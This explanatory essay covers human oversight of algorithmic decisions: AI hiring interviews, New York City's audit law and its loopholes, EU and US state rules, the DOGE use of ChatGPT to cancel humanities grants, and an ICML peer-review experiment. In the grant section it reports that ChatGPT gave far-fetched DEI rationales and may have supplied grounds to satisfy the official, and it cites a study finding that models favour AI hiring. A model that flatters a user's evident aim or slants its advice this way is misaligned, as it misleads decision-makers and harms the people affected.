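Recruiters didn't treat the AI's interviews as authoritative. They gave applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores, mostly by giving "medium" where they might have given "low". But when deciding on offers, they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. They may have distrusted the scores, or responded sensibly to the fact that the scores no longer separated weak candidates from average ones. They also took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's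 *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

Recruiters who reviewed a human-led interview had conducted it themselves, unlike those who reviewed an AI-led interview. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from having different people interview and judge the candidate, which a company could do without AI. The study is also limited to one company, one country and one kind of job, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company after the experiment ended.

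Applicants' reactions can also change who reaches the recruiter. *Better Together* (2025) describes field experiments in which recruiters received a report from an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the interview. Those who did may have wanted the job more, so their persistence, as well as the report, could explain any improvement in hires.

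#### Live suggestions during an interview

*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) describes interviews that a person conducts while an AI suggests questions. Simulated interviews took 10.1 minutes without the tool and 12.7 or 13.8 minutes with it, depending on the version. Interviewers who used it reported a strong sense of control and said that they had to filter the suggestions.

This looks like use without deference. But the evidence is partly self-reported, and in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who called the advice unimportant sometimes followed it closely. A suggested question also leaves more room for judgement than a suggested candidate, because the interviewer still hears the answer.

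### Why following helped in some studies and not in others

The most important difference is that the job test had a record of predicting who would stay, which gave managers a good reason to follow it. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment deferred to the tool even though nobody gave them evidence that it could pick better candidates, and by design it couldn't.

*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice, found that the language models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt AI hiring tools.

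Participants who followed the biased tool were also choosing between equally qualified candidates after a few minutes' reading, so almost any advice could sway them. The companies' managers could draw on interviews and had time to form preferences. People may accept advice when they have no opinion and reject it when they have a strong one, regardless of how good the advice is. If so, human review offers little protection against a subtle bias and still loses some of the benefit of an accurate test. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

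Paying recruiters for accuracy gives them a motive to weigh the advice, a motive that Wilson and colleagues' participants lacked. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a bonus at stake, but it gave them no way to know when the better tool was wrong, and they did worse than the tool alone.

Recruiters would have needed regular feedback on their overrides to override recommendations well. Dell'Acqua gave them a little feedback during practice and none afterwards, and Wilson and colleagues gave none. Managers at the 15 companies faced the selective labels problem, because they never saw how long the green applicants they turned away would have stayed in the job.

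Tenure is also a narrow measure of a good hire. It makes sense for a company that spends weeks training people who then leave, but much less for a research laboratory that wants a brilliant chemist for two years. People may stay because they have few other options, and a test could lengthen the average stay while disadvantaging older or disabled applicants. Hoffman and colleagues' evidence supports following the test to reduce turnover, but it doesn't establish that the test was fair, and their check on output covers only some of the workers.

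Applicants seem to value human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two 2026 studies in which people thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. An employer could earn that goodwill even if the manager always agreed with the AI.

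## New York City's audit law and other rules for hiring tools

The applicants suing Workday could not get its bias tests because the company's lawyers had directed the testing. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to publish some test results for the hiring software they use. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to regulate the person who reviews the software's output, or the decision based on it.

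### What employers must publish

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. It applies to any "automated employment decision tool" used in hiring or promotion. The statute defines such a tool as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024).

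An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers who skip any of these steps.

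The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could in theory cost about $546,000. A fine that large would worry most companies only if they expected the city to detect the violations.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have to select 24% of the women to reach 0.80.

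Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, and keep using the tool. But the figure could help a rejected applicant who sues under another law, so an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it.

The four-fifths guideline is a rough test. If only 100 men and 100 women applied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 30% against 21% about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, it almost never would. The ratio also looks better when a tool advances most applicants. If software advances 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but the second group is rejected two and a half times as often as the first.

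Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how the scores are distributed on either side of the median. Here is a simple case with 200 applicants, in which the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

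| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | – |
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The audit would report perfect equality, although nearly everyone who got an interview came from Group A.

The data used in an audit can also mislead. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules allow an audit to use other employers' records in some circumstances, and largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In a hypothetical case, ten employers each have 100 applicants from each of two groups. Nine of them select 30 from each group, and the tenth has set up the software so that it selects 30 from one and 15 from the other. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 285/300, or 0.95. Workday raised the same problem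 when it said that its customers configure its features differently, but in this example pooling hides a disparity at one employer.

The audit must cover sex and race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. It does not have to cover age or disability, so it could have left out age discrimination, the main claim in Derek Mobley's collective action. It also does not have to examine whether the people the tool selects do the job well. An impact ratio of 1.00 therefore gives an employer some evidence about fairness, but no evidence that it should follow the tool's recommendations.

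### How an employer can put itself outside the law

The city took two drafts and two public hearings to settle the details, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) recounts. The final rule gives "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. A tool falls under the law only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
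- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit in any other circumstances. For example, the law would not cover an employer that gives the software's score 30% of the weight, the interview 35% and a work sample 35%. It also would not cover an employer that honestly believes its recruiters give the score little weight. That belief may be wrong, since people in experiments have followed advice that they called unimportant.

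The recruiter who opens only the 40 files marked "strong" out of 400 is a harder case. The law counts screening as an employment decision, and the label alone screened out the other 360 applicants. Her employer might argue that the label is only one factor because she decides whom to hire after interviews. I expect a regulator would win that argument, but it would first have to find out about the recruiter's habit, and the employer initially decides whether the law applies.

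### Few audits and little enforcement

Very few employers have published audits or notices under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 audits from the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

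The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't "substantially assist" their hiring decisions. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that are ignoring the law. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse figures may not have published them.

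In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

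According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints are a poor remedy because an applicant who never learns that software screened her won't know to complain. The department has agreed to most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections should catch employers who hide a covered tool, but they won't help with tools that the law's definition leaves out.

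### European rules on reviewers and scores

New York City lets an employer avoid an audit by giving people a bigger part in the decision. The EU's AI Act requires human involvement but doesn't exempt a tool because of it. The Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

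These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute, and this at least stops a provider from assuming that any human reviewer is adequate. But a recruiter can be fully aware of automation bias and still not know which recommendations are wrong. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch.

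Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. A company might try to avoid these requirements by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

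The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

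Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection. The applicant could demand an explanation only from whoever made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Judge Lin used a similar argument for treating Workday as the employers' agent. If courts apply SCHUFA to recruitment, a vendor's "low" label could count as a decision when recruiters rarely consider anything else.

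It is less clear how anyone would prove that a recruiter draws strongly on a label. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. In Dane County, though, the judge agreed with about 70% of the bail recommendations without seeing them, so a high rate of agreement can overstate a tool's influence.

### Connecticut, California and Colorado

American states have recently passed their own rules. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) changed the state's discrimination law, effective 1 October 2026, so that an employer's use of automated technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. However, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and how the employer responded.

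This gives employers a reason to disclose tests that Workday was able to withhold, since a company can hardly ask for credit for results it won't show. The ban on the defence may achieve less than it seems to, because the same provision prohibits refusing to hire someone "because of" race, age or another protected characteristic, and a complainant may still struggle to prove that was the reason when nobody has explained how the software works.

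For tools that employers deploy from October 2027, Connecticut also requires written notice before the decision. The notice must give the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it uses and the sources of that data. The rules cover any output that "meaningfully alters the outcome". This is broader than New York's test because the score doesn't have to outweigh everything else. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, and companies may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

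California's new law covers firing and discipline, not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), says that from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Employers must give dismissed employees a written notice, and those employees can ask for a description of their own data.

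The law's weak point is that it lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as unproductive because a faulty scanner missed a third of the parcels he handled. A manager who checks the flag against the scanner records will find that they agree. Eric Loomis's judge had a similar problem when he used COMPAS to corroborate a view he had formed largely from the criminal record that COMPAS also used. Other evidence the law permits, such as witness interviews or the employee's actual work, would be much more likely to expose the fault, but the employer chooses which evidence to use.

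The statute doesn't define "primarily" either. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the statute sensibly requires the employer to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new act requires disclosure, lets people correct their data after an adverse decision, and lets them ask for "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. Developers must give employers documentation covering a tool's known limitations and how people should review its output, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated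 Decision-Making Technology*.

Colorado's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but a federal court order restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a review on the grounds that it is commercially unreasonable will have to support its refusal with specific evidence.

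Colorado's drafters also tried to address the question of influence, which New York left to employers. One option in the August draft, described in the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), would have presumed that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the decision matched it. An employer could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. This is a good test because it shows whether the person would have reached the same result alone. It works better for a shortlist of five than for 400 applications, because employers buy the software to avoid reading that many.

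### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Several of these rules depend on a person noticing when the algorithm is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this kind of oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide it. They judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly and often override it in the wrong cases, and explanations of its output don't reliably help.

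Green thinks this kind of safeguard can be worse than none. An agency may adopt a doubtful tool because a person will check the results, so it never has to show that the tool is good enough to use. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output. The vendor can also advertise the software as better than human judgement while citing human judgement as the protection against its mistakes.

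Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review that case. Green was writing about governments, and private employers have no obvious equivalent of this public review, but a regulator could ask an employer for the same evidence.

The experiments with recruiters mostly support his view of what people can do, but reviewers don't always fail. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had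 information from the call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

Defenders of human review can therefore reply that it works under the right conditions, and that most employers haven't tried to create them. Reviewers need training on the kinds of mistakes their tool makes, information the tool didn't use, and enough time. Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters took 20 seconds per application, and at that pace someone could read the 360 unopened files in two hours. But those recruiters were right only 72% of the time, so a useful review would take much longer.

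Publishing override rates would also help, although a rate alone is ambiguous. If reviewers reverse 3 of 10,000 rejections, the tool may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. An employer could test this by mixing 100 randomly chosen rejected applications with accepted ones, removing the labels and giving them to experienced recruiters. If the recruiters wanted to interview 15 of the 100, that would suggest the tool had rejected good applicants and the reviewers had missed it. The recruiters could also be wrong, and the employer would have to hire a few of the 15 and see how they did to find out.

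## The use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities research grants

Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was good enough for a task before using it. In March 2025 two US officials skipped that step and used ChatGPT to look for links between humanities grants and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). By 3 April they had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. Scholars and writers sued, and a federal judge in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. The ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), quotes the emails,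 spreadsheets and testimony that show how Fox and Cavanaugh worked.

### How the endowment normally decides

A panel of experts reviews each application to the NEH, and staff make a recommendation. The application then goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chairman and 26 private citizens with a record in the field. Except for some small grants, the chairman can't normally approve or reject an application until the Council has given its advice.

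Adam Wolfson, who has twice served as acting chairman, testified that chairs accept the Council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust peer review. Nobody in the case measured how well the peer review panels choose. But the reviewers have read the application and know the subject, and a chairman who doubts their advice can ask them to explain it.

The NEH almost never cancelled grants. From his two decades or so at the agency, Wolfson could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and the ones he described involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

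### From a spreadsheet to 1,400 letters

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to DEI, as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and two other subjects in Trump's orders, environmental justice and "gender ideology".

Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

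He then turned to the grants that staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the applications or looked at the projects' websites.

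Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald testified that he didn't know ChatGPT had produced the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose "rationale" made clear that they had no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

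DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the NEH's email system. The letters didn't mention ChatGPT or explain what was wrong with the particular project. One version said that the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" to further the president's agenda.

Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write the book. The letter cancelling the grant came four weeks before it was due to start.

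### An anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction

One of the projects was *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to its description, the stories are about how to bear witness, remember victims and go on living after such destruction. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI because it "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights "witnessing, memory, and resilience".

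The answer summarises the book accurately, so its mistake is harder to catch than an invented court case, because looking up the facts would only confirm them. Someone has to read the answer sceptically to notice that it gives no reason why a book about Jewish writers is about DEI.

Fox defended this kind of answer under oath. He said a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalised female voices. He also described a minority subject as one focused on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". That definition covers the anthology, but it would also cover a study of Victorian poets that DOGE put on its "To Keep" list.

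McDonald disagreed with Fox about several comparable projects. When lawyers asked him about a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall, a Catholic university, he said it was neither DEI nor wasteful. He also disagreed about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on black people in the years after the American Civil War. DOGE cancelled both grants anyway, along with the anthology's.

### Why the question produced so many false positives

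Dictionaries define DEI roughly as a set of values and policies for including people whom institutions have often shut out. Measured against that, many of ChatGPT's answers were absurd:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
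| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| New pavilion at a whaling museum | Offers an "inclusive" experience |
| History of how the plastics industry changed building codes | Shows how the industry influenced city officials |

The words "at all" mean that even the slightest connection to DEI is enough. Most work in the humanities is about some group of people, so a determined reader can nearly always find one. "Relate to" is also much broader than "promote", since a book attacking diversity programmes would relate to DEI as much as a book praising them.

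Without a definition, ChatGPT had to rely on whatever it associated with the term. Grant applicants often use words such as "inclusive" and "community", partly because Congress told the NEH to support work on minority, rural and tribal cultures. The whaling museum had promised visitors an "inclusive, inquiry-based" experience, where "inclusive" probably meant only that everyone could enjoy the exhibits.

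The required format made things worse by leaving no room for "unclear" or "only slightly". A language model also produces its text in order, so unless it works through the question before replying, it answers yes or no first and then writes an explanation to match.

McMahon also suspects that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but the wording alone could explain the results. ChatGPT did sometimes answer no, for example about a West Texas programme in which veterans and other residents would discuss war literature.

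Fox was also searching grants that NEH staff had already rated as unrelated to DEI, so there was little to find. Suppose 20 of 500 such grants did promote DEI. A model that found all 20 but wrongly flagged a quarter of the other 480 would flag 140 grants, and 120 of them, or six out of seven, would be mistakes.

Some answers didn't follow the instructions. The one about plastics, for example, is nearly 180 characters long. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes a longer version of the prompt, which also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". If that version is right, Fox took some care over the wording of the explanations but didn't define DEI.

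#### What a test would have involved

A research funder can measure a language model's mistakes before using it to sort proposals. The NEH's staff could have agreed on a definition, labelled 200 grants by hand and compared their labels with ChatGPT's, perhaps in a few days. If staff had cleared 190 of the grants and ChatGPT had flagged 50 of those, Fox would have known that ChatGPT's false positive rate was about 26%.

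People could then have read the full application for every flagged project. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason. At 20 minutes each, reading those applications would have taken about 350 hours, or a week's work for nine people. That is a modest amount of work for a decision about $100 million, and the readers would have had information that the model lacked. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County also had information that their software lacked when they caught some of its wrong scores.

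Testing ChatGPT's classifications would have saved the grants for the Dutch house and the Roman laws, but it wouldn't have made the policy lawful, because the court's objections apply equally to grants that ChatGPT classified correctly.

### The ruling of May 2026

McMahon found that the cancellations broke the law in three ways.

The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's opinions. The NEH funds scholars to speak for themselves, and its terms say that their views aren't necessarily the agency's. She called the DEI cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". Cancelling grants because Biden's administration had awarded them was also unconstitutional, because it penalized recipients for their perceived political association.

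A whaling museum expresses no view about DEI, but McMahon said that the officials' reason for acting matters even when they are mistaken about the project. She relied on a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor.

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to treat people equally, and officials need an exceptionally strong justification for sorting them by race or religion. Fox's search terms named racial and other groups. ChatGPT often gave a project's racial subject as its only reason for answering yes. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans because the series would recognise their contributions, although it had cleared the project about veterans in West Texas. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

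DOGE also had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH funding to the chairman, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he had written in an email of 1 April that the decision was DOGE's, and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

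#### The government's case

The government argued that voters had elected a president with different priorities and that he was entitled to stop funding work that didn't fit them. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may fund one activity and not another, and in 1991 it upheld rules that kept federal family-planning money away from abortion. The government also said that it was cutting waste and rewarding merit, and that a dispute over cancelled grants was a contract matter that belonged in a different court.

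The point about elections is serious, because if an administration could never change what the NEH pays for, each president would be bound by the last one's tastes. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had written the restriction in the family-planning case, while it had told the NEH to support several of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. The NEH had also already awarded these grants, and nobody at DOGE had compared them on merit with anything else.

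The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Fox described the answers as only an "intermediary step". There is some truth in this, since Fox never told the model to treat a project about Jewish writers as DEI. But he chose the tool, wrote the question and used the answers. Neither he nor the government could name a grant he spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

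McMahon wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that classifications the government adopts in its official actions are its own. She compared blaming ChatGPT for them to a lawyer blaming AI for invented cases in a brief. Her reasoning would also cover a vendor's risk score, although it is easiest to apply when, as here, the same people ask the question and act on the answer.

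#### The remedy and the appeals

The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government must withdraw the letters, but the order doesn't require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Recipients who want a court to order payment may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims.

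WTOP News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) that it was unclear on the evening of the ruling whether the government would appeal. The scholarly associations already had a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which the judge had refused to consider in 2025. That appeal doesn't concern the cancelled grants. The appeals court scheduled a hearing on it for 29 May 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

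### Deference, or reasons for a decision already made?

Nobody knew how accurate ChatGPT was at this task, and nobody could have found out without a definition of DEI. McDonald, the only person who tried to override its answers, had no power to do so. Grant holders couldn't see the answers about their projects, and The Authors Guild, one of the groups that sued, says they had no opportunity to appeal. The man whose name was on the letters didn't write them or choose which grants to cancel.

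This looks at first like extreme deference. Fox pasted in explanations that made no sense and apparently never rejected any. Someone weighing the answers would surely have questioned the one about the Roman laws.

But the rest of the evidence suggests that DOGE had mostly made up its mind. McDonald said the aim was "a clean slate". On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent him a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million left to claw back. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which means he was asking it for reasons rather than a verdict.

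The numbers also fit this reading. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 projects, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. The government had marked 1,057 of the listed projects as DEI, so roughly 400 were cancelled without that label. McDonald's email shows that DOGE was planning to cancel even projects described in their "rationale" as having no connection with DEI. Even if ChatGPT had answered no about the anthology, its grant would probably have been cancelled.

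ChatGPT's answers may still have mattered in some cases. Fox said the search was meant to put more grants "on the road to termination", so a yes could have been decisive for a project that staff had cleared. But ChatGPT mostly gave DOGE cover, as a risk score can for a judge who cites it. It supplied over a thousand short explanations that made a blanket policy look like a series of individual decisions.

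That appearance had some effect inside the NEH, where McDonald argued with Fox about particular rationales as if better reasons might save a project. He might have objected sooner, or more broadly, if he had known the rationales came from a chatbot that had seen only a summary. He testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

### What the lawsuit brought out

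The NEH's usual checks apply when it awards grants, but none of them stopped DOGE from cancelling grants. The agency's technology chief told a grant holder that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

The courts nearly missed the use of ChatGPT too. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. They didn't show how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel, and contained nothing about DOGE's part or AI. McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald also had to answer questions under oath. Some of the officials' messages were gone from Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, but the judge found that the plaintiffs could prove their case without them.

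The new evidence changed part of the result. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that in July 2025, before she knew ChatGPT had been used, McMahon suspended the cancellations because they probably violated the First Amendment. She also barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else. But she found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown DOGE had probably exceeded its powers. They won on that point only after they obtained McDonald's email and the officials' testimony.

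Getting that far took a year, several national organisations and two teams of lawyers. Kadetsky and the other individual plaintiffs had grants of at most $60,000 each, and few people could afford to bring a case like this for a grant of that size.

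## Language models in peer review at machine learning conferences

The NEH's expert reviewers had no say when DOGE cancelled the grants they had recommended. At machine learning conferences, the reviewers themselves have started using language models, and few people know the technology better than they do. Conference organisers have tested some of these uses, whereas Fox and Cavanaugh never tested their use of ChatGPT.

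### How a conference picks its papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each reviewer gives a paper a score from 1 to 6, states how confident they are, and writes comments. The authors can reply. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then leads a discussion and recommends a decision to more senior organisers.

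ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Its 2026 reviewers wrote about 91,000 reviews for the main track, or roughly five each. Reviewers are almost never paid, and many are graduate students or other early-career researchers (Verma, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026). Some have little choice about reviewing, because ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each submission and may reject the papers of anyone who fails in the job. Busy authors therefore have a stronger reason to submit a review than to spend a day on it.

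### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. In 2026 it ran two policies side by side. One kept the ban, and the other let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written. Reviewers under the second policy couldn't ask the model to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

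Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and reviewers could state a preference. Half the reviewers asked were happy with either policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and 16% preferred the ban.

Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to randomise only where nobody had objected. They randomly selected a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed limited AI help and applied the ban to them.

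| | Ban | Limited help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the length of the reviews differed noticeably. They were about 7% longer when the policy allowed limited help.

The researchers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who would accept either one. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers with at least one reviewer under each policy. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, and reviews under the permissive policy were again slightly longer.

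Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy in the first comparison, but not in the second. Adjusting for review length halved the difference in the first. The area chairs may have been rewarding length, as people did in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, when they gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

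### What the near-zero effects can show

Neither policy allowed a model to judge a paper, so even if every reviewer had complied, the experiment would have compared reviewing without AI to reviewing with a little help from it. It would have provided almost no evidence about reviewers who let a model decide.

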